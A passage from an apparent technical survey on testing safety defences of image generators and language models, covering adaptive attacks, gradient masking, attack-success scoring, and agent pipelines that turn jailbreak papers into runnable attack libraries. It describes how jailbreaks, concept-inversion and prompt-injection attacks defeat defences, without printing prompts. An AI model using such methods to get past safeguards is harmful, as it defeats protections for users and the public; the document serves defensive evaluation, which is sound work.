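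Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, made the same argument for image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong label. The quantity to keep small is

E_(x,y) [ max_(x′: d(x,x′)<r) L(f(x′), y) ],

which is the average, over pictures x with correct labels y, of the worst error L that any change smaller than r can cause in the classifier f. Researchers can rarely compute this maximum, so they approximate it with whatever attacks they have. Random testing doesn't help much. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker goes looking for it.

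A defender who claims that a defence works has to show that no attack can break it, so one working attack refutes the claim. But the attack must stay within the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues don't count it as a break if an attacker changes a picture in a way the defence never claimed to resist. By the same rule, an attack that feeds a latent into the model doesn't refute a claim about a website that accepts only text.

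The large retests of published defences concern image classifiers and language models, so they apply to image generators only by analogy. If anything, the gap between K and A should be wider for generators, because their attackers can type anything, while an attacker of a classifier usually has to keep each change tiny.

### Fitting the defence to the test

The test becomes easier still if the developer also used K to build the defence. Training then chooses the weights θ roughly by

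θ_K = argmin_θ [ max_(a∈K) ASR(a; θ) + λ × loss of image quality ],

where λ sets how much quality matters. Testing θ_K on K again mostly measures whether the training worked.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, shows how misleading tests against known attacks can be for language models. The researchers tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (users trying to get forbidden output) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads). They attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human attackers. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

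Several of the 12 defences used known attacks for training. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of prompt injection, let through 2% of attacks on a fixed benchmark but 96% of the new ones. RPO tunes a protective instruction on earlier jailbreaks, and the new attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so scoring errors don't explain these results. But they favoured the attacker by setting no tight limit on computing power and, in attacks on filters, by using the filter's confidence score, which a hosted service would normally hide. The success rates are good evidence that a determined attacker can break the defences, but they don't measure how often ordinary users would.

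A defence can also pass its test only because it recognises side effects of existing attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a detector that adds random noise to a picture and rejects it if the classifier's scores shift too much. Standard attacks tend to produce pictures that the classifier gets wrong either narrowly or with abnormal confidence, and the detector catches both. Its developers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues made pictures whose scores resembled those of an ordinary picture, and detection fell to 17% or less, then to zero after one refinement of the attack. A prompt filter that recognises today's attacks by their garbled wording would presumably have the same weakness.

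Training against attacks can still work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* retests a classifier trained on attacks that its developers generated afresh throughout training. The classifier still labelled 47% of pictures correctly under attack, and the retest didn't invalidate its developers' claims. But the protection mostly covers the kind of change used in training. Similarly, the image-generator defences AdvUnlearn and RACE resist token searches but not learned embeddings.

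### Gradient masking

White-box attacks usually follow a gradient, which shows what small change to the input would bring the attacker closer to success. The attack makes that change, recalculates and repeats. A defence can disrupt this calculation even though the dangerous inputs still work. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a weak defence look strong until someone searches for those inputs in a different way.

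*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covers nine defences from one 2018 conference that were said, without mathematical proof, to resist white-box attackers. Seven depended on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Some of the defences contained a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran so many calculations in sequence that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. Attackers can get around all of these obstacles. For example, they can deal with randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

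Tramèr and colleagues describe k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that masks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the classifier, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values are kept, so the classifier's error jumps up and down instead of changing smoothly. A gradient that is correct at one point is therefore useless a short distance away.

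The strongest version of k-Winners-Take-All, which included adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues first ran the standard attack for 400 steps instead of the original 40. This caused some failures, but apparently by chance, because the error didn't rise steadily. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each picture, which smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. They concluded that the defence had made adversarial training worse.

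*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists results that should make a tester suspicious, and Carlini and colleagues add another check, which is to attack an unprotected model. The right-hand column of the table below adapts these checks to image generators.

| Suspicious result for a classifier | Equivalent for an image generator |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Prompts prepared without the model beat a search that uses its weights |
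| Random changes find failures that the attack misses | Plain requests succeed where the search fails |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate | Allowing more attempts doesn't raise it |
| The attack fails on a similar unprotected model | The attack fails on the generator before erasure |

Any of these results suggests that the attack is faulty, in which case a low attack success rate is no evidence that the defence works. An attack that passes all four checks may still be a poor one.

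Diffusion models need extra care because random noise makes every gradient an estimate, and Yin and colleagues found that a poor estimate weakens the attack.

### Weak attacks and default settings

An attack can fail because nobody tuned it to the defence. Its default settings suit the systems on which its inventors tested it, and breaking a new defence may require a longer search, a different step size or a different measure of progress. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises, which would show that the attack hadn't finished. They see few realistic threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

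According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of classifier-defence developers who used adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they took from leading conferences. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But it does show that a defence may still be weak even if its paper reports testing it with adaptive attacks. A common fault was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only well-known techniques.

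One of the thirteen defences had a weakness also seen in image generators. The classifier drew random numbers each time it labelled a picture, and it mislabelled even unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the classifier mislabelled it. A test that allowed one try per picture would have missed most of this weakness.

Attackers can also do better when they know how a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an automated search beat MELON, a language-model defence, 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with full details of the method.

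### Untested entry points and new kinds of violation

Tests can also miss the part of the system that a later attack targets. A defence tested only with prompts may not protect against attacks through other inputs, such as the inverted latents that defeated Receler, or against changes to the weights.

Developers sometimes state which attacks their defence doesn't cover. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains a generator's text encoder until a small second network can't tell encodings of forbidden prompts from encodings of similar harmless ones. Its threat model covers attackers who write or optimise prompts but excludes those who change the weights. The paper leaves resistance to retraining, which matters once the weights are public, for future work.

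New abilities in the model cause a different problem, because they change what counts as a violation. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading Between the Pixels* that seven image generators could produce harmless-looking pictures containing forbidden written text. A nudity detector would score every such picture as a success for the defence, however many attacks the tester ran. In the notation above, an old test for harmful scenes has the wrong s as well as too small a K. A developer who adds an ability has to reconsider the list of violations before rerunning any old test.

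### Scoring several attacks together

Even with a fixed list of attacks, the way testers combine the results can hide most of the failures. Suppose three attacks each break a different 10 of 100 prompts:

| | Prompts 1–10 | Prompts 11–20 | Prompts 21–30 | Prompts 31–100 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | breaks | – | – | – | 10% |
| Attack B | – | breaks | – | – | 10% |
| Attack C | – | – | breaks | – | 10% |
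| Best attack for each prompt | breaks | breaks | breaks | – | 30% |

The average over the three attacks is 10%, and so is the best single attack,

max_a mean_x s(a, x) = 10%.

But an attacker who has all three can use whichever works on each prompt, which gives

mean_x max_a s(a, x) = 30%.

The second formula matches the claim at the start of this section. Carlini and colleagues recommend its equivalent for classifiers, mean_x min_a f(a(x)), where f is 1 when the classifier is still right. If the three attacks had all broken the same ten prompts, both formulas would give 10%. Carlini and colleagues say that, in practice, the result of the strongest single attack on a classifier is often close to the combined figure. It is unclear whether this holds for generators, because the erasure papers seldom publish the results needed to calculate it.

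When one defence does better against attack A and another does better against attack B, neither result alone shows which defence is safer. Scoring each prompt by its worst result across both attacks gives a combined rate that does, provided both defences were tested under the same threat model and with equally careful attacks.

The method requires all the attacks to start from the same list of forbidden requests, but published attacks often come with their own prompts. The judge's mistakes also accumulate across attacks, as they do across repeated attempts, so testers need to recheck the successes. A combined rate means little without the number of attacks it covers.

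### What 2026 erasure papers test against

Three papers from 2026 give a rough idea of current practice in concept erasure. The third, *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026), introduces a method that tries to stop a model from generating one subject, such as a breed of dog, without making it worse at generating similar ones.

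| Paper | Generators tested for nudity | Attacks on nudity erasure | Attack designed for its own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FlowErase-RL* | FLUX.1 Schnell, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (ordinary prompts only) | MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk | None reported |
| Farashah and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5, FLUX.1-dev | The same four | None reported |
| Shi and colleagues, main text | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None, only ordinary I2P prompts | None reported |

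The four attacks date from 2023 and appeared at conferences in 2024. They were built for older Stable Diffusion models, while FLUX has a different denoising network and an additional text encoder. Neither of the first two papers reports a test with concept inversion, an attack that is just as old. The omission matters because Farashah and colleagues compare their method with AdvUnlearn, which averages only 1.38% on three sets of attack prompts for nudity. Nguyen and colleagues had already defeated AdvUnlearn with concept inversion, though on cartoon characters.

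*FlowErase-RL* reports an average ASR of 8.73%, with a highest single figure of 14.76%. The average includes ordinary prompts as well as attacks, and it counts Ring-A-Bell three times because that attack has three prompt sets. The paper defines ASR unusually, as the number of exposed body parts detected after erasure divided by the number before. Its 8.80% for ordinary prompts means 53 detections, compared with 602 for the unprotected model.

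The figures also show that the most effective attack depends on the defence. UnlearnDiffAtk does the most damage to ESD and EraseAnything, MMA-Diffusion to a method called DVE, and one of the Ring-A-Bell sets to FlowErase-RL. Leaving out any of these attacks would make at least one of the methods look more robust than it is.

UnlearnDiffAtk, which is meant to search using the model's weights, scores 4.91% on FlowErase-RL, less than ordinary prompts do. That is one of the warning signs in the table on gradient masking, though the gap could also arise because the two tests use different prompts. The attack can work on this generator, since it scores 87.14% on EraseAnything. A search adapted to FlowErase-RL would help to show whether the defence is strong or the attack is getting stuck.

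Farashah and colleagues ran white-box versions of UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion. They also tested models from which they had erased ten celebrities. GLoCE, a rival to TEA, left the celebrities recognisable in 5.2% of pictures from ordinary prompts, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 38% of the time. Against TEA, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 2 of 50 pictures (4%), so the true rate for this attack could be as high as about 14%. TEA did better than AdvUnlearn and another method, DES, by only one picture.

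A white-box search adapts its prompts to the defended model, but the attack's design stays the same. An adaptive tester would start from how TEA works and look for what its training does not change. The paper's ethics statement says "we introduce no new attack and release no new adversarial prompts". Withholding the prompts is reasonable, but researchers can run a new attack and report only its success rate.

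Shi and colleagues say the last stage of their method removes concepts irreversibly and prevents "residual concept recovery", but the main text reports no attempt at recovery. When the method has several subjects to erase, it first checks which appear in the prompt and applies only the matching edits. An obvious adaptive test is whether attack prompts get past that check. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on TEA, so unfamiliarity with the attacks can hardly explain the missing test. More likely, the researchers were mainly interested in preserving similar subjects.

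### What fixed and adaptive tests are good for

Fixed sets of attacks are still useful because they take few resources to run, anyone can repeat them, and they allow comparisons between papers. Farashah and colleagues kept an older nudity detector for their main results for this last reason, even though they found that it flagged clothed people in some FLUX pictures. If published prompts still produce forbidden images, the defence has failed, and no new attack is needed to show it. Fixed sets also represent the many real attackers who only copy what they find online. *The Attacker Moves Second* similarly notes that filters can stop unsophisticated attempts even though skilled attackers get through.

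Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. They are right about claims that a defence holds against every attacker, but a fixed set of attacks is better for regression tests because its results stay comparable from one version to the next.

Fixed prompts become less effective as models change, however. In Farashah and colleagues' tests without any erasure, MMA-Diffusion's prompts produced nudity 93.2% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 67.9% on FLUX.1-dev and 43.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The prompts may suit the older model's text encoder better, or the newer models may generate less nudity. A low score on a new generator is therefore hard to interpret without the score for the same generator unprotected. With TEA, the rate fell to 1.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, about 1% of the unprotected rate, and to 5.4% on version 3.5, about 12% of the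 unprotected rate.

Adaptive testing takes much more work. Rebuilding the defences for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* took five times as long as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues, who also estimated in 2019 that only one paper retested old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. The result also depends on the tester. A low attack success rate can come from a poor attack as well as a good defence, and developers have an incentive to stop once their own attacks fail.

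Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. That conclusion looks less certain now that automated searches in *The Attacker Moves Second* have broken most of the defences they were tested on, and systems such as STACE can propose and code new attacks. But on a selected set of cases in the same paper, automated search succeeded in 69%, while more than 500 human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

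No amount of skill turns a failed attack into proof of safety, because the next tester may think of something else. Mathematical proof could in principle cover every attack, but the proofs available for classifiers in 2019 covered only small changes to particular pictures. Farashah and colleagues do prove a bound for their erasure method,

R_c ≤ R_n + ½ d.

Here R_c is the chance of a forbidden image from prompts that ask for the erased subject, R_n is the same chance for harmless prompts, and d measures how well the best available classifier can tell the two groups' encodings apart. If the encodings are indistinguishable, d is zero and prompts for the erased subject are no more likely than harmless ones to produce a forbidden image.

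The bound is sound, but it doesn't establish the claim at the start of this section. The check on d used a simple linear classifier, which may miss differences that the image generator can still use. More importantly, R_c is an average over a distribution of prompts, but the claim is about the maximum over attacks. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, and the bound can hold even if such prompts exist, as long as they are rare.

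## Turning new attack papers into runnable tests

A published attack is no use for testing a defence until someone has working code for it. The website of JailbreakBench, a benchmark for language models, explains why that can be hard: some researchers withhold their prompts or code, and some rely on commercial services that keep changing. A team that wants to keep an attack library current has to repeat the same steps for every new paper:

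1. Find the paper.
2. Decide whether the attack fits the threat model.
3. Write code that carries out the attack, or adapt the researchers' own.
4. Compare the copy with the published result.
5. Add it to the library, with its date, its source and the access it needs.
6. Run it on every defended model.

Three recent systems automate much of this for language models, where attacks are called jailbreaks. STACE, the agent system that attacks concept erasure, also draws on published papers, but it uses them to propose new attacks, so it doesn't need to reproduce the published ones faithfully.

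### Finding papers and deciding which ones fit

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language-model agent to search for new attacks. The agent starts from the papers behind the attacks it already has and queries Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for related work from the past year. It scores each paper on how new the method is, how much it differs from the attacks already in the library, and how well it reportedly worked on similar models. Papers that score above a cut-off advance to the next stage. The agent also combines ideas from several papers into attacks that nobody has published.

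The one-year window would be a problem for image generators, because a defence may not have been tested against older attacks. Concept inversion dates from 2023, yet at least two erasure papers from 2026 report no test with it. AutoRedTeamer also assumes a black-box attacker and adapts the attacks it finds to fit that assumption. This suits a hosted service, but for a downloadable model it would leave out attacks that use the weights, which include some of the most effective against erasure.

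Language models can do a good part of the screening. Alotaibi and Ahmed screened 154 candidate papers by hand for their survey and kept 50. They then gave each paper's title and a short summary to two language-model agents, one told to exclude doubtful cases and the other to include them. The agents agreed on 89.6% of the papers (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.781). Both accepted all 50 papers that the researchers had kept and rejected 88 of the other 104, and they disagreed on the remaining 16. For an attack library, it makes sense to include doubtful papers, since an unnecessary paper only takes some time to read, while a missed one leaves a gap in the tests. However, the agents were screening papers by topic. Screening for a threat model is harder because summaries often omit the access and the number of queries an attack needs.

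### From paper to code

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) splits the programming among three agents. The planner reads the whole paper, along with any official code, and writes a detailed specification of the attack's steps, templates, default settings and stopping rules. The coder turns the specification into a module for a shared framework and keeps patching it until it runs. The auditor, which never runs the code, compares the module with the specification line by line and sends it back if anything is missing, wrong or added without explanation. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the auditor has accepted the module.

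The system implemented 30 attacks, 22 with the help of official code and eight from the papers alone. Each attack took between 3 and 96 minutes, with an average of 28.2. Fang and colleagues considered only papers that reported results on one of two standard sets of harmful requests, so these attacks were probably easier to check than a random selection.

Across five attacks, copies made from the paper alone succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, and using the official code raised this to 86.3%. The original papers reported 77.0%, about midway between the two. Papers often leave out details such as default settings and retry rules, which can strongly affect the success rate.

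The shared framework handles access to the target model, logging and scoring, so each module contains little beyond the attack. For the attacks with official code, this reduced the total amount of code from 22,714 lines to 9,549. Using a shared framework also makes results easier to compare, although a bug in the shared code could distort the results of every attack.

The specification was the weak point. When Fang and colleagues replaced the planner with a weaker model, the success rate of one complex attack fell from 100% to 46%, whereas removing the planner lowered it only to 94%. This is probably because the coder follows the specification and the auditor gives it priority over the original code, so neither is well placed to catch errors in the specification.

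*Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids writing new code for each paper. A language model extracts a structured record of when the attack applies, its steps in order, what may vary and when to stop. The record links its main claims to passages in the paper. Fixed rules then turn the record into a reusable package, called a Skill, which another model uses to write the test cases. For multi-turn attacks, that model writes all the user's messages in advance, so attacks that react to the target's answers need extra code.

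Paper2Skill used about 33,000 tokens per paper to build a Skill, compared with 3.86 million for Jailbreak Foundry, though most of Jailbreak Foundry's tokens were cached and therefore cheaper. Writing each test case took Paper2Skill about 70,000 more, so after about 55 cases it has used as many tokens as Jailbreak Foundry needs to build an attack.

These pipelines create their own security risks. Fang and colleagues warn that a paper or code repository could contain hidden instructions aimed at the agents, and recommend treating both as untrusted. They also acknowledge that ready-made attack code makes misuse easier, which is a good reason to restrict access to the library.

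### Checking the copy against the original

The usual check is to run the copy under the conditions of the original experiment and calculate the gap,

Δ = success rate of the copy − published success rate.

For n attacks, there are two obvious ways to summarise the gaps:

mean gap = (1/n) Σ Δ_i, and mean absolute gap = (1/n) Σ |Δ_i|.

In the first, a copy that is much too strong cancels out one that is much too weak. The second counts both as errors. Jailbreak Foundry's mean gap was +0.26 percentage points, its mean absolute gap was 5.7 points, and the individual gaps ranged from −16.0 to +20.0. (Three of the printed gaps don't match the success rates beside them. Recalculating from those rates gives a mean absolute gap of 5.9.)

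The cancelling is much more obvious in Paper2Skill's results for six attacks:

| Attack | Test cases | Published rate | Copy's rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEA | 520 | 90.38% | 79.81% | −10.57 |
| FITD | 100 | 88.00% | 82.00% | −6.00 |
| ICE | 520 | 72.60% | 84.42% | +11.82 |
| GPP | 520 | 71.20% | 71.15% | −0.05 |
| LSR | 200 | 28.00% | 65.50% | +37.50 |
| SSR | 100 | 87.00% | 53.00% | −34.00 |

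The copies average 72.65% and the originals 72.86%, but the mean absolute gap between a copy and its original is 16.7 points, and only one of the six copies came within five points. The two largest gaps are far too big to be chance, since the standard errors of those copies' rates are only about 3 and 5 points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the close averages don't establish equal effectiveness. They ran each attack once and counted cases without a clear verdict, about 10% of the total, as failures.

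A small gap for a single attack doesn't prove that the copy is good either. Too few retries and a lenient judge can offset each other. If the original succeeded 100% of the time, a copy that is too strong will match it exactly. Two versions can also have the same success rate but succeed on different requests.

The gap between a copy's success rate and the published rate can be misleading, as Jailbreak Foundry's copy of an attack called ReNeLLM shows. Fang and colleagues compared the full system's copy with the original code and found the main steps, the search and the stopping rule intact, yet the copy succeeded 72.4% of the time, against a published 58.9%. The rate was 56.0% without the auditor and 58.0% without the planner, so the gap alone would suggest that removing either agent improved the copy.

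That comparison was part of a manual audit of four attacks, which gave each copy up to two points on each of eight criteria, including control flow, search budget and default settings. All four copies passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16. For another attack, the team ran the original and the copy on the same three requests. Both versions succeeded on the same two and failed on the third. These checks are better evidence that a copy is faithful than a matching average is, but they covered only a few of the 30 attacks.

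Wu and colleagues score fidelity separately from success. They first list the core facts about an attack from its paper, without looking at the Skill. Precision P is the share of the Skill's statements that the paper supports, and recall R is the share of the core facts that the Skill retains, with half marks for partial matches. The fidelity score is

100 × 2PR / (P + R),

so a Skill can't score well by being accurate but incomplete. The full system averaged 87.94. Leaving out the structured record lowered the score to 69.03, though the two versions may not have had the same inputs or budgets. Three of the full system's 30 Skills still contained at least one severe error. Language models did the scoring, so these figures also depend on how well they read the papers.

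### Repairing only the copies that fall short

If a copy scores more than 10 points below the published rate, Jailbreak Foundry sends it to another agent for one round of repair. The repaired version replaces the old one if it scores at least as well. Jailbreak Foundry doesn't inspect copies that score more than 10 points above the published rate in this way, although they may be just as unfaithful. Of the 30 copies, four finished more than 10 points above the published rate, and two finished more than 10 points below it even after repair.

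This rule pushes the average gap up. For example, four copies with gaps of −15, −5, +5 and +15 have an average gap of zero. Repairing the first copy so that its gap is zero, while leaving the copy at +15 uncorrected, raises the average to +3.75.

The effect in Jailbreak Foundry was probably smaller but still large compared with the reported average. Repair improved the mean gap of the six worst copies from −16.2 to −7.6 points, which raised the mean over all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points. Without repair, the overall mean would have been roughly −1.5 instead of +0.26.

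Some of the copies that undershoot may have done so by chance. If an attack's true success rate is 80% and testers try a perfect copy on 50 requests, the measured rate will be more than 10 points too low about 3% of the time. If they then rerun the copy and keep the better score, the improvement looks like a successful repair. A perfect copy that scores 10 points too high by chance keeps that score because testers don't rerun it.

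Zero may not be the right target for the average either. Researchers tend to publish the settings that worked best, so faithful copies would probably do slightly worse than the originals. A low score can also have causes outside the attack code. Jailbreak Foundry's largest shortfall, 16 points, remained after the repair attempt. According to the repair notes, the main logic already matched the original, and the difference probably came from details such as message formatting.

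If the only aim is to find failures, a copy that is stronger than the original is welcome, because a forbidden output is a failure whichever method produced it. Fang and colleagues attribute their largest overshoot partly to better retries, which a real attacker could also add. The bias matters when someone reports that a defence resists a particular published attack, or compares a new result with an old one. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the original copy, documenting the reason for each change and testing the revised version on new requests. They also warn that tuning a copy only for success can make it less faithful to the source. A fairer repair rule would be to inspect large gaps in both directions and accept a change only if the paper or the official code supports it.

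### Which attacks to admit

AutoRedTeamer tests each new attack on part of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and uses 30% success as the threshold. In the main text, the agent refines an attack that scores below 30%. The pseudocode is stricter and adds an attack to the library only if it scores above 30%. A threshold like this keeps out broken code with little effort. But it measures how well an attack works on one target, so a poor implementation of a paper's attack can pass and a perfect one can fail.

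Success rates vary enormously between targets:

| Attack | Low result | High result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAIL-CON-CIT | 0% on GPT-OSS-120B | 94% on GPT-5.1 | Fang and colleagues |
| PAIR | 4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% on Llama 3.1 70B | Zhou and colleagues |
| FewShot | 3% on GPT-4o | 42% on Llama 3.1 70B | Zhou and colleagues |

AutoRedTeamer succeeded only 28% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though it could choose from its whole library of attacks. A strict 30% threshold measured on that model would presumably have left the library empty. A rare success is most informative on the models that resist most attacks. Half of Jailbreak Foundry's 30 attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, but one of the others succeeded 82% of the time.

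The same problem arises with image generators. *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack* (2024) lists Ring-A-Bell as getting past concept erasure but not text filters. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested Ring-A-Bell on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a prompt filter and an image filter, and it succeeded 0.5% of the time. But when Yin and colleagues tested it on ESD, a concept-erased model without those filters, it recovered violent content 88% of the time. Applying the 30% rule to the result with filters would discard an attack that defeats ESD.

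An attack's own success rate also says little about what it adds to a library. In the notation of the previous section, where s(a, x) is 1 if attack a succeeds on request x, adding an attack b to a library K raises the combined success rate by

mean_x [ max_(a∈K∪{b}) s(a, x) − max_(a∈K) s(a, x) ].

An attack that succeeds on 5% of requests can add more to the library's coverage than one that succeeds on 40%, if the library already covers the 40% but none of the 5%. Weak attacks can also become useful in combination. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the combinations their system reused included attacks with low individual success rates.

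A strict threshold is particularly unsuitable for regression tests. It would exclude attacks that the current defence blocks, because they score near zero, but testers need those attacks to check whether a later update lets them through again.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) instead accepts any kind of attack, including white-box and adaptive ones, and archives the prompts they produce. This keeps useful attacks but doesn't show whether they have been reproduced well. A sensible compromise would be to admit an attack if its code follows the source and it works on at least one target where the original worked, such as an unprotected model. Testers can then record its results separately for each defence and run it less often against defences it rarely beats. If a reproduction fails even on the original target, they should record the failure so that nobody mistakes the missing result for evidence of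 safety.

### What image generators would need

Jailbreak Foundry covers only text attacks that don't need the target's weights. Fang and colleagues say that white-box attacks would need access to gradients, and that attacks involving images would need other kinds of input and their own judges. An image version would have to accept at least these kinds of attack:

| What the attack supplies | Example | What the tester needs |
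|---|---|---|
| Prompts prepared in advance | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion | The ability to send prompts |
| Prompts found by querying the target | SneakyPrompt | Repeated queries |
| Prompts found with the target's weights | P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk | The weights |
| A learned embedding | Concept inversion | The weights and a way to insert embeddings |
| An inverted latent | The latent tests in *M-ErasureBench* | A way to insert latents, and usually the weights |

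The library should record exactly what each attack needs, because the usual labels are ambiguous. Jin and colleagues, for example, call Ring-A-Bell a white-box attack, although it needs only a public text encoder. The library also has to store the search code for attacks of the middle three kinds. If it kept only the prompts or embeddings that beat an earlier model, testers would run the same fixed test against every later model.

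Each attack also needs an image judge, and the tester has to use the same judge and threshold as the original paper before comparing success rates. The generator's version, sampler and guidance strength should match too. Lu and colleagues found that changing the sampler alone could bring erased subjects back.

To test an attack on a defended model, the tester may also have to rebuild the defence, which adds another source of error. Human researchers already get very different results this way. For Ring-A-Bell against ESD, one of Lee and colleagues' success rates for nudity was 53 percentage points higher than Yin and colleagues', so an automated copy of the attack could match one figure and badly miss the other. Testing the copy on the unprotected generator first would help show whether the attack or the rebuilt defence caused a gap.

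The tester also needs many pictures because each one starts from random noise. Suppose the original and the copy each produce 50 independent pictures and both succeed about half the time. The 95% margin of error on the gap between their success rates is then about 20 points, so a rule that requires repairs at a 10-point gap would often be triggered by chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 800 pictures on each side. Because success rates vary widely between prompts, several pictures from one prompt give less information about the overall rate than the same number from different prompts.

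Running a whole library of ten attacks against eight defended models, with 400 prompts per attack and ten pictures per prompt, produces 320,000 pictures. At two seconds per picture, that takes a single processor about a week. White-box searches take longer because the attack runs the denoising network many times for each prompt before it makes the picture to be tested. Testers could save time by starting with a small sample for each attack and defence, but they would miss some attacks that succeed on only a few prompts.

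### Shared benchmarks for image generators

JailbreakDiffBench is the closest thing image generators have to a shared attack library. It includes 10,000 harmless prompts, 3,750 forbidden requests and 2,000 attack prompts for testing filters, plus a set of 400 forbidden requests for comparing attacks. Jin and colleagues relabelled existing data by hand and found serious errors. In I2P, the prompt set that many erasure papers use, they classified 36.3% of the prompts as safe or irrelevant and another 35.1% as copyright cases. A low rate of forbidden images on I2P is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works than it appears to be.

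The published results cover five attacks on seven generators, each behind the same prompt filter and image filter. The benchmark calculates the attack success rate as

ASR = (1/n) Σ C_p(p) × C_i(D(p)) × J(D(p)),

where p is one of n attack prompts and D(p) is the resulting picture. C_p and C_i are 1 if the prompt filter and the image filter let it through, and J is 1 if the judge calls the picture harmful. The written definition of success also requires the picture to match the original forbidden request, but this formula leaves that condition out.

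No attack succeeded more than 8.25% of the time on any generator, so all five would have fallen short of a 30% threshold, but for different reasons. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57% of the prompts from an attack called DACA got past both filters, but only 8.25% produced a harmful picture. Most of DACA's prompts apparently got through because the rewriting had removed what made them harmful. Ring-A-Bell's prompts rarely got past the filters, which Jin and colleagues attribute to random-looking words that a language model easily detects. A library that stores only the final rate doesn't record why each attack failed, so it can't show which attacks would become dangerous if the operator removed or replaced a filter.

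With three other benchmarks, users apparently still have to turn new attack papers into tests themselves. *SPQR* (2025) tests whether a model's safety training survives harmless fine-tuning, and found that it often doesn't, so users of downloadable models can weaken a defence without meaning to. *T2ISafety* (2025) compares 15 diffusion models on fairness, toxic content and privacy, and provides its data and an automatic evaluator. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) includes code for comparing erasure methods.

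JailbreakDiffBench comes with more ambitious plans for staying current. Jin and colleagues presented the paper on 22 October 2025 and described the benchmark as "continuously updated". That was a statement of intent at release, and it is unclear whether any new attacks have been added since. The supplement announces a public leaderboard where researchers can submit sets of attack prompts, and describes plans to add closed models, inpainting and more defences.

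A leaderboard like this depends on other people to find, implement and check each new attack. It also accepts attacks only as finished prompts, so it can't include concept inversion or inverted latents, or rerun a search against a new defence.

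## Deciding whether a generated image counts as a violation

An attack success rate depends on which pictures a judge calls violations, so two judges can get different rates from the same pictures. Suppose a 2024 paper reports that an attack succeeds on 30% of prompts, and a 2026 paper reports 3% for the same attack. The developer may have improved the defences, or the second team may have used a judge that misses more violations or defines nudity more narrowly. Nobody can tell from the two numbers alone. A fair comparison needs the same judge for both sets of pictures and a check that it is about equally accurate on both, because a detector that worked on the blatant pictures of an older generator may fail on the subtler ones that get past newer filters.

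The best evidence on judging violations comes from *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), which the company White Circle published in September. *RISE* introduces a new attack, but it is more useful as an audit of how earlier researchers measured success. White Circle advertises automated red-teaming and guardrails on its website (White Circle, *Control AI Safety*), so it benefits commercially if generators look unsafe and older testing methods look poor. But the study also includes a lot of evidence against its own judge.

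### Precision, recall and kappa

To check a judge, testers ask people to label a set of pictures and compare the labels with the judge's decisions. The two usual measures are

precision = violations the judge flagged / all pictures it flagged,

recall = violations the judge flagged / all violations in the set.

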